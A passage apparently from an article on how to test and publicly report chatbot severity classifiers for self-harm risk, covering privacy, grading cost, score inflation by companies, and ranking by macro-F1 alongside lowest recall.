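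System cards, which AI companies publish when they release a model, mostly don't report a classifier's accuracy at each severity level. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 gives the share of safe replies for each category of disallowed content, including self-harm. That share measures how the chatbot responds, not whether a classifier monitoring the conversation can tell moderate risk from severe.

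### Privacy, cost and gaming

Testing a classifier on real conversations requires someone to read them, which people in distress may not expect. Akpinar and colleagues suggest validating detectors on synthetic and existing public data to avoid routine review of users' conversations. But a classifier may behave differently in real use, and Akpinar and colleagues warn against assuming its probability estimates will remain accurate there. A service could ask users for permission to review their conversations, though those who agree may not be typical.

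Publishing the results raises fewer problems than collecting them, since a confusion matrix contains no text. Very small cells could still identify someone, such as when a report lists one severe conversation from a teenager who speaks a rare language. The service could merge such cells in the public version and give the full counts to an auditor. To protect the posts, Krishnan and colleagues release only their identifiers and labels, and only to named researchers who sign an agreement. If a writer deletes a post, researchers who request the data later can't retrieve it.

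The main cost is human grading. Running Claude Haiku 4.5 on 61,000 posts would cost about $64 at the price Krishnan and colleagues measured. At two minutes per post, a person would need about 2,000 hours to grade them, or roughly a year of full-time work. Enrichment greatly reduces the number of cases to grade. In the earlier example with a screening tool, annotators found 61 high conversations by grading 1,980, whereas a random sample would have needed about 28,000. But the weighted estimate was less stable. A small company could reasonably start with an enriched sample and two or three groups, as long as it labels the rest as unknown.

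A company can inflate almost any published score, for example by choosing easy test conversations, tuning its thresholds on the test set or redefining a difficult level. A confusion matrix makes some of these tricks easier to spot but doesn't prevent them. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long regarded platforms' transparency reports as public relations, and argues that disclosures must be independently verifiable. The DSA's audits are meant to help with that verification. For a severity classifier, the strongest protection would be a test set that an outside body keeps secret and replaces regularly.

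Detailed results could also help abusers by revealing the languages in which a classifier misses the most abuse. The DSA has a workable compromise for audit and risk reports. A company may remove details from the public version if publishing them would create significant security vulnerabilities, but it must give regulators the complete version and its reasons for the removal.

### One number for ranking

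People who compare dozens of systems need some way to put them in order, and they won't read a confusion matrix for each. Macro-F1 can still serve this purpose if the score of the worst level appears beside it. For the three classifiers in the running example, the scores are:

| Classifier | Macro-F1 | Lowest F1 | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.712 | 0.471 (medium) | 0.750 (medium) |
| B | 0.710 | 0.140 (high) | 0.075 (high) |
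| C | 0.630 | 0 (high) | 0 (high) |

Reporting either the lowest F1 or the lowest recall across severity levels alongside macro-F1 reveals Classifier B's weakness, but lowest recall is the safer choice. If 99% of conversations are low severity and 0.1% are high, false alarms reduce A's F1 for medium to 0.097. B's lowest F1 stays at 0.140, so B would rank above A on that measure despite missing nearly every emergency. Recall doesn't change with how common each level is, and a program that gives every conversation the same grade has a lowest recall of zero.

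The lowest score across levels is noisier than the average and tends to be too low. Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 0.80 at each of four levels and the test has 50 cases per level. By chance, the lowest of the four measured recalls will be about 0.74 on average. With ten cases per level, it will be about 0.67. A ranking should therefore name the worst level and give the number of test cases at that level, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a real weakness or chance in a small sample.
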